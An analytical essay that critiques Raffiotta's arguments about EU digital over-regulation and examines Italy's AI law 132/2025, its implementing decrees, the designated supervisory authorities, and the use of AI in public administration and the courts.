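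Raffiotta also writes that 40 of 141 European "unicorns", start-ups that reached a value of over $1 billion, have moved abroad since 2008. The figure comes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but Legal Dive quotes the report's total as 147. With that total, the share that moved falls from 28% to 27%.

The dates are a bigger problem for his argument. Draghi's figures cover 2008 to 2021. The GDPR applied only from May 2018, and the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, NIS2, the Data Act and the AI Act all came after 2021. Most of the laws Raffiotta criticises therefore can't have caused these departures. Older rules may have played a part, and Draghi blames "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" in the text published as the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Draghi's Report* (2024). But he says these rules push founders towards American venture capital and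 the American market, which would attract many of them anyway. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion in Europe and $80.8 billion in the United States in 2024.

The European Investment Bank (2025) also writes that many companies are considering a move to the United States because they expect better access to money and markets there. Science|Business' *Targeted tax incentives and labour reform are among changes that could keep innovative companies in Europe* covers a study whose researchers interviewed companies that had relocated. All the companies interviewed had moved only partly, keeping their technical and research work in the EU. A unicorn counted as lost to Europe may therefore still employ its engineers there.

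Raffiotta cites another figure from the European Tech Alliance, that compliance can absorb "up to 30%" of a technology company's resources. In *How to balance tech sovereignty with competitiveness* (2025), the alliance says it represents 33 European technology companies. Its members know their own costs but also benefit from lighter rules, and "up to" describes the worst case. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* covers an industry survey in which nearly a quarter of respondents said they had spent more than 30% of their budgets on compliance. This suggests that such costs do occur, but that most respondents had spent less.

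A 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the medical technology association, comes closer to showing a cause. More than half of the roughly 470 companies surveyed said they were giving the EU lower priority when launching new devices. But the survey was about the medical devices regulation and took place two years before the AI Act existed, so it doesn't show harm from the overlap between the two.

Several of the largest figures in the article are market sizes. Raffiotta cites €96.9 billion for online advertising, €160 billion for medical technology and about €2,000 billion for what he calls digital procurement. The last figure is the Commission's estimate for everything public authorities buy, including roads and buildings. These totals show how much business the rules might affect, but not how much overlapping rules cost.

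Raffiotta also cites a November 2023 survey of 1,048 data protection professionals by Noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints against companies. By his summary, the survey found that the GDPR had raised awareness but had not created a culture of compliance, partly because enforcement was weak and uneven and breaking the law could make economic sense. He uses it to show that differences between member states are harmful, and the finding of uneven enforcement supports him. But the finding of weak enforcement supports nearly the opposite of his conclusion, because if companies profit from ignoring the GDPR, the obvious remedy is to enforce it better. Companies that don't comply also aren't paying the full cost of compliance, which makes it harder to blame that cost for their lack of growth.

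There is better evidence that data rules impose costs. MIT Sloan describes a study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that companies collected and analysed data significantly less intensively after the GDPR than before. The researchers estimated that the law had raised the average cost of data by 20%. Raffiotta could have used this result, although it concerns one law and does not measure the effect of overlap. It also leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained.

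CNIL (2025) warns against applying such findings too widely, because most studies of the GDPR's impact cover the digital economy or online advertising, where business models depend on personal data. CNIL argues that generalising from advertising would overstate the cost to other firms. CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has an interest in the question, but its point about sampling is sound.

### Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom

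Raffiotta recommends that the EU learn from countries with lighter rules. He praises Japan for regulating particular uses through existing laws, voluntary guidelines and new interpretations of copyright and data protection law. He describes South Korea and the United Kingdom as having taken a "wait-and-see" approach, citing a 2023 British white paper and Nardocci (2025).

That description of South Korea was already out of date. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, a year before his article appeared, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies have duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, and must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The largest models face extra safety duties, for which the government set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly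 €18,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. South Korea now has a lighter general law, but it includes an automatic threshold of the kind Raffiotta wants to abolish.

Japan fits his description better. He doesn't mention the general AI law it passed in May 2025, but that law mainly promotes AI research and use and has no penalties. The British white paper also matches his account, since its plan was for existing regulators to apply five broad principles without a new AI statute.

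However, the British approach may not solve the problem he describes. It leaves AI to separate regulators for data, competition, communications, finance and medicine, each interpreting the principles for its own field. A company could therefore face fewer rules but just as many authorities. Raffiotta also offers no evidence that any of the three countries has attracted more investment or produced better AI because of its approach.

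### His proposed amendments and the Digital Omnibus

Raffiotta's most specific proposed amendment to the AI Act would move safer systems to a lower risk class. The Act already allows two kinds of downgrade. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. Under Article 7(3), the Commission can remove a whole use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't reduce overall protection.

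Articles 6(3) and 7(3) don't quite cover what Raffiotta has in mind. Suppose a company develops a much safer program for sorting job applicants. Article 6(3) depends mainly on the program's task, which hasn't changed, and Article 7(3) would remove every similar program from the high-risk category, including the unsafe ones. His amendment would fill this gap, but someone would have to check that the new safety measures work, and authorities do that largely through the high-risk duties. A downgrade might make sense after a system had passed those checks, and would then save the company work on later versions.

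He also wants wider use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under an authority's supervision. The AI Act already requires every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others, and protects companies from administrative fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Raffiotta doesn't say what further freedom they should have. He also proposes that some burdensome duties should expire. The Act's regular reviews partly serve the same purpose, but a duty stays in force after a review unless lawmakers act. Automatic expiry would put more pressure on lawmakers, but would leave companies unsure whether a duty they had paid to meet would continue.

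Public investment is the other part of his plan. He argues that a legal system with demanding standards must help small firms and public offices pay to meet them, and must fund computing infrastructure and training. He notes that only 55.6% of people in the EU have basic digital skills, against a target of 80% by 2030, and proposes short certified courses for workplaces and public offices over two or three years. He also wants independent monitoring of how digital rules affect firms of different sizes, which would provide some of the evidence missing from his article.

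Events have moved in Raffiotta's favour on timing. He wrote that Brussels had rejected calls to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. That was true in the summer of 2025, but the Commission proposed a delay on 19 November, a month before his article went online. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the resulting amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

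The delay addresses one of his most practical complaints, that companies would face binding duties before the European standards bodies had finished the standards explaining how to meet them. The Commission's proposal also came close to several of his other requests. It gave the AI Office more power to supervise systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, provided for a sandbox at EU level, and made it easier to use sensitive data to detect bias. Raffiotta had asked for exemptions where the GDPR's rule of collecting as little data as possible conflicts with the need for large, representative datasets.

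But the Digital Omnibus leaves the compute threshold in place, creates no procedure for downgrading an individual system and gives none of the high-risk duties an expiry date. It also adds a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people. Postponing a duty doesn't make it any simpler, and the duties in the hospital example remain. PrivacyWeb reports that the European Tech Alliance, an industry group, supported postponing the Act's transparency duties but wanted a longer delay, along with guidance on fundamental rights assessments that matched the data protection authorities' own. In May 2026 the alliance was still complaining about overlap between the GDPR, the AI Act and the platform laws, according to Digital Watch's *European Tech Alliance urges EU to simplify digital rules instead of adding new ones*.

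## Italy's Law 132/2025, public administration and the courts

In his 2025 article, Raffiotta counts the national acts that accompany EU legislation as part of the over-regulation he criticizes. His main Italian example is cybersecurity, where a 2019 decree-law created a protected "perimeter" of essential public and private networks. He lists five further decrees that fill in its details, on top of the EU's NIS rules. Law 132/2025 likewise supplements an EU regulation and depends on later decrees.

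### From bill to law

The Italian government approved the bill on 23 April 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. In its November 2024 opinion on the bill, the European Commission asked Italy to align the definitions with the AI Act and to avoid rules that duplicated the Act or restricted AI more than the Act does.

The Senate passed an amended text on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies changed it again on 25 June, so it returned to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September. One of the Chamber's changes removed the Senate's requirement that most AI systems for public use run on servers in Italy. The final law merely lets public buyers favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

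The official text, Parlamento italiano's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has 28 articles. Most contain principles, short rules for particular sectors, or powers for the government to legislate later. A few have immediate force. Article 26, for example, makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of them without their consent.

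### The promise of no new duties

Under Article 3(5), the law creates no duties for AI systems and general-purpose AI models beyond those in the AI Act. The clause fits the Commission's request and is the kind of restraint critics of over-regulation want from national parliaments.

Article 13 of Law 132/2025 requires lawyers, accountants and other professionals to tell clients in plain language about the AI systems they use. The AI Act has no such rule for a lawyer who uses AI to search case law. Article 4 of the Italian law requires parental consent before children under fourteen use AI, and Article 7 gives patients a right to know about its use in their care.

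The easiest way to reconcile these articles is to read Article 3(5) narrowly, as covering only duties attached to the system itself, such as testing and documentation. Parliament would then remain free to regulate professions, health care and family matters. A court would probably choose this reading, because a broad one would make Article 13 pointless. Under it, the clause would protect a software company from an extra Italian risk assessment, but the company's lawyer would still have to write an extra notice.

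### The implementing decrees

Parliament left much of the detail to legislative decrees, which have the force of statute but are written by the government within criteria Parliament sets. Article 24 gave the government twelve months to adapt Italian law to the AI Act and to regulate the unlawful use of AI. Article 16 gave it the same time to write rules on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. Article 16 expressly forbids duties beyond those in the AI Act in the areas the Act covers, a limit that Article 24 does not repeat.

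The Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two decrees on 10 June 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* quotes Alfredo Mantovano, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, as saying that the decrees made Italy the first nation with a comprehensive national AI law. The claim is doubtful outside the EU, since South Korea's general AI law had already been in force for over four months.

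The first decree, Legislative Decree 160/2026, has applied since 30 September. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), it amends the criminal code and the code of criminal procedure, and allows real-time biometric identification with a judicial authority's permission. In civil cases, it presumes a causal link between a breach of the rules and the damage.

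The presumption could make it much easier for an injured person to win a claim. Suppose a company skips a required test on its recruitment software and then rejects an applicant. She would normally have to prove that she lost the job because of the missing test, which is very hard without access to the system. A presumption relieves her of much of that burden. The Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole EU in 2022 but dropped it in 2025. Italy has therefore given injured people a protection that the EU did not adopt, but this increases variation between member states, which is one of Raffiotta's complaints.

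The second decree deals mainly with the authorities and with training. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), dated 14 July, is the data protection authority's opinion on the draft, which Article 24 required. The Council of Ministers gave final approval on 4 August, as Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026) reported. Legislative Decree 179/2026 is dated 7 October, three days before the twelve-month deadline, and took effect on 23 October. It also extends trade secret protection to components of AI training, a subject close to that of Article 16.

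New employment rules also test the promise in Article 3(5). NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* (2026) reports that employers must tell staff about systems that affect decisions, that employees can ask how much AI influenced a choice, and that sanctions based on unlawful use of AI are void. The AI Act already requires employers to tell workers about high-risk systems, and it expressly lets member states protect workers more generously. The Italian rules are therefore probably compatible with EU law even where they add to it, but employers still have to read both the Italian and EU rules.

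### Two government agencies as AI authorities

Article 20 makes AgID the notifying authority and ACN the general market surveillance authority, with powers to inspect and impose penalties. ACN is also Italy's contact point for the EU.

AgID and ACN both answer to the government. The prime minister or a delegated minister supervises AgID, and the prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN. Critics of the bill argued that this conflicts with Article 70 of the AI Act, under which national authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias". The data protection authority had already asked for the role in March 2024, citing its independence. A rival Senate bill, S. 1245, would have created a separate AI authority.

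The government kept its two agencies, which is reasonably defensible under the wording of Article 70. The article covers how authorities exercise their powers and leaves states considerable freedom in how they organise those authorities. It does not require the complete independence from ministers that EU law requires for data protection authorities.

Article 74(8) of the AI Act is stricter for high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections, where AI can affect a person's liberty or vote. For these systems, a state must choose its data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence. The Commission made this point in its 2024 opinion, but Article 20 of the Italian law still named ACN without an exception for these fields.

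The second decree corrected this. According to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, a commentary of November 2026, it reserves the fields in Article 74(8) for the data protection authority. The final division of tasks is therefore less concentrated than the explanatory report on the draft suggested:

| Authority | Main task under the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AgID | Approves and monitors certification bodies | Government agency |
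| ACN | Supervises AI systems in general | Government agency |
| Bank of Italy, Consob and IVASS | Supervise high-risk AI in banking, finance and insurance | Independent regulators |
| Data protection authority | Supervises AI in the fields of Article 74(8), including justice | Independent authority |

The objection still has some force outside those fields. A system that decides who qualifies for public benefits is high-risk under the AI Act, but Article 74(8) does not cover it. ACN will therefore supervise software that ministries and other public bodies use on citizens, even though its head depends on the prime minister. This is a clear conflict of interest, and the decree doesn't remove it. However, nothing suggests that ACN has treated a public office leniently, and the duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027.

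Raffiotta's 2025 article cites Italy's two authorities, designated under Article 20, as an example of how the AI Act multiplies regulators. He adds that companies, public offices and citizens often have no clear procedure for finding the right regulator. He doesn't discuss the two agencies' ties to the government in the article, or give a view on the rest of Law 132/2025.

For Raffiotta's purpose, the figure of two overstates the number of new authorities, because AgID and ACN existed long before the law and Italy only gave them new tasks. But a company that works with AI may have to deal with more than two authorities. These include any of the six in the table, as well as the communications authority AGCOM, which keeps its powers over online platforms.

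Choosing ACN also reduces one of the overlaps in his examples. ACN already receives incident notices under NIS2, so the hospital with the leaked patient records would send ACN both its cybersecurity notices and any AI Act notice. The hospital would still have to notify the data protection authority, but it would deal with two authorities instead of three.

Raffiotta's criticism is justified on coordination between ACN and the data protection authority, which is the law's weak point. Article 20 sets up a committee of the heads of AgID, ACN and the government's digital department, joined by the financial regulators when a matter concerns them, but the data protection authority has no seat. The law requires the AI authorities to cooperate with independent authorities in general, but it gives no procedure for a case in which ACN and the data protection authority disagree about the same system.

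### AI in public offices

Under Article 14, public offices are to use AI to work faster and improve their services. They must let the people concerned know how it works and keep a record of its use. AI may only support a decision, and a person keeps the power to make it and remains solely responsible for the result.

Italian judges had already reached much of this. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) note that a 2016 reform of the Digital Administration Code repealed a rule that had provided for automated systems in public decisions. Soon afterwards, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on software that assigned newly hired schoolteachers to posts around the country. Teachers complained that it had ignored their preferences even though posts were available in the provinces they had chosen.

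In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted that offices could use algorithms but found for the teachers, because nobody could explain how the algorithm in this case had distributed the posts. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, it set out three requirements. People must be able to learn that an algorithm took part in a decision and understand its logic. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The office must prevent discrimination, including by correcting inaccurate data. The court added that a supplier's wish for confidentiality could not justify keeping secret how an algorithm works.

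These judgments still matter because Article 14 may not cover every algorithm. Law 132/2025 uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program that ranks applicants by a fixed points formula might therefore fall outside Article 14, although it could treat people just as badly as an AI system could. The 2019 requirements would still apply to it. Galetta and D'Ancona say such rule-based systems are more common than machine learning in the cases they study.

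How far AI may go in preparing a decision is less settled. *Il Tar Puglia dà il via libera all' uso dell' intelligenza artificiale* (2026), on the news aggregator Zazoom, summarises a Puglia administrative court ruling that allowed AI only in the initial phase of administrative acts. If the summary is accurate, the court was stricter than Article 14, which permits support at any stage. A single regional ruling would not settle the question nationally.

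### A benefit refusal prepared by software

Suppose a town pays a benefit to households with an income below €10,000 a year and does not count one-off emergency grants. A woman applies, and an AI tool sorts the payments in her records, calculates her income as €11,200 and drafts a refusal. But it has wrongly counted an emergency grant of €1,500. Her income under the rules is €9,700, so she qualifies.

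An official who sees only the total and the draft will probably sign. To make the decision herself, she needs to see the list of payments and the tool's label for each one, and to know that grants don't count. She also needs the authority to change the result and enough time to review the case. If her office expects 120 decisions in a six-hour day, she has three minutes for each. Her signature would satisfy the wording of Article 14, but she would hardly be exercising the decision-making power the article protects.

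Article 14 does not say how thorough the check must be. The duty to record the use of AI helps somewhat, because the office can count how often its officials change a draft. If they accepted every one of several thousand drafts, the tool might be excellent, but more likely they had stopped checking. A manager could test this by inserting a few drafts with known errors.

Under Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure, the town must normally tell the applicant why it intends to refuse and give her ten days to respond. If it still refuses, it must state its factual and legal reasons. She could spot the error at once if the notice listed the €1,500 grant as income, but not if it gave only the total or only the fact that a system calculated it.

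EU data protection law could also apply. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The same could be true of the tool's output if a town's officials nearly always follow it. The GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions with suitable safeguards, but Article 14 of the Italian law would be a poor basis for authorising them because it requires a human to decide.

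Making one person solely responsible is meant to stop officials from blaming the computer. It may also leave a junior official blamed for errors made with a tool she didn't choose and can't inspect. The article partly addresses this by requiring offices to adopt technical and organisational measures and to train their users, but they must do so with their existing staff and money.

The opposition Democratic Party's group in the Chamber of Deputies, Deputati PD, attacked the law for its lack of new funding, which it contrasted with the €100 billion it said France had made available for AI. The comparison is misleading, since most of the French money was private investment, and Article 23 of the Italian law allows up to €1 billion of public venture capital for AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. But that money goes to companies, so the criticism holds for public offices. The government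 later put €100 million into teacher training, according to the headline of the Italpress report. Officials who handle benefits need training as much as teachers do, and in Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026) the government itself called training the condition that makes the national AI strategy possible.

### Judges and AI

Article 15 is firmer than Article 14. Whenever AI is used in judicial work, the *magistrato* (a judge or public prosecutor) alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling to give.

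The government's original bill would have allowed AI only for organising and simplifying judicial work and for legal research. The final text drops that limit and instead reserves the decision for the judge. This is closer to the AI Act, which permits tools that help a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but generally treats them as high-risk.

Support and decision are harder to separate in a court than the article suggests. Suppose a judge uses an AI tool to summarise 2,000 pages of evidence, and the summary leaves out a witness who contradicts the main account. The judge then weighs the evidence in the summary conscientiously. Formally, she has made every decision that Article 15 reserves to her, but the summary has determined which evidence she sees. She could reduce the risk by checking the original documents on every disputed fact and by letting both sides see and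 correct the summary, but Article 15 requires neither step.

Until the AI Act fully applies, the Ministry of Justice must authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting AgID and ACN. This should keep judges from pasting confidential files into a public chatbot. But it also gives the ministry influence over judges' tools, and the choice of summarising or search software can affect what they read. The data protection authority partly offsets this influence by supervising high-risk AI in justice. The authorisation rule does not cover the administrative courts, which hear many disputes between citizens and the state.

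Article 17 sends cases about how an AI system functions to the ordinary tribunals, even when the sum is small enough that the case would otherwise have gone to a justice of the peace. This should give the parties a professional judge for a technical question, although a claim for a few hundred euros may become slower and more expensive.

### Raffiotta's work on discrimination and identification

Raffiotta wrote a 2024 book chapter on AI and gender equality and has worked on a research project on AI and gender discrimination. Law 132/2025 lists equality between the sexes among its general principles, and Article 11 forbids discrimination by sex when employers use AI to manage staff. Neither provision includes a method for detecting such discrimination. A recruitment tool trained on a company's past choices can favour men without using sex as a criterion, for example by marking down applicants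 with gaps in employment. An official or manager who reviews one application at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern, so human review of individual decisions can't replace testing the tool's results across many applications.

He also published an article with Massimiliano Baroni in the *BioLaw Journal* in 2022 on AI, identification tools and the protection of identity. It predates the decree on real-time biometric identification by four years. He appears to have written much less about AI in the courts. His proposals for stronger judicial review concern the authorities that regulate digital technology, not judges' own use of AI.
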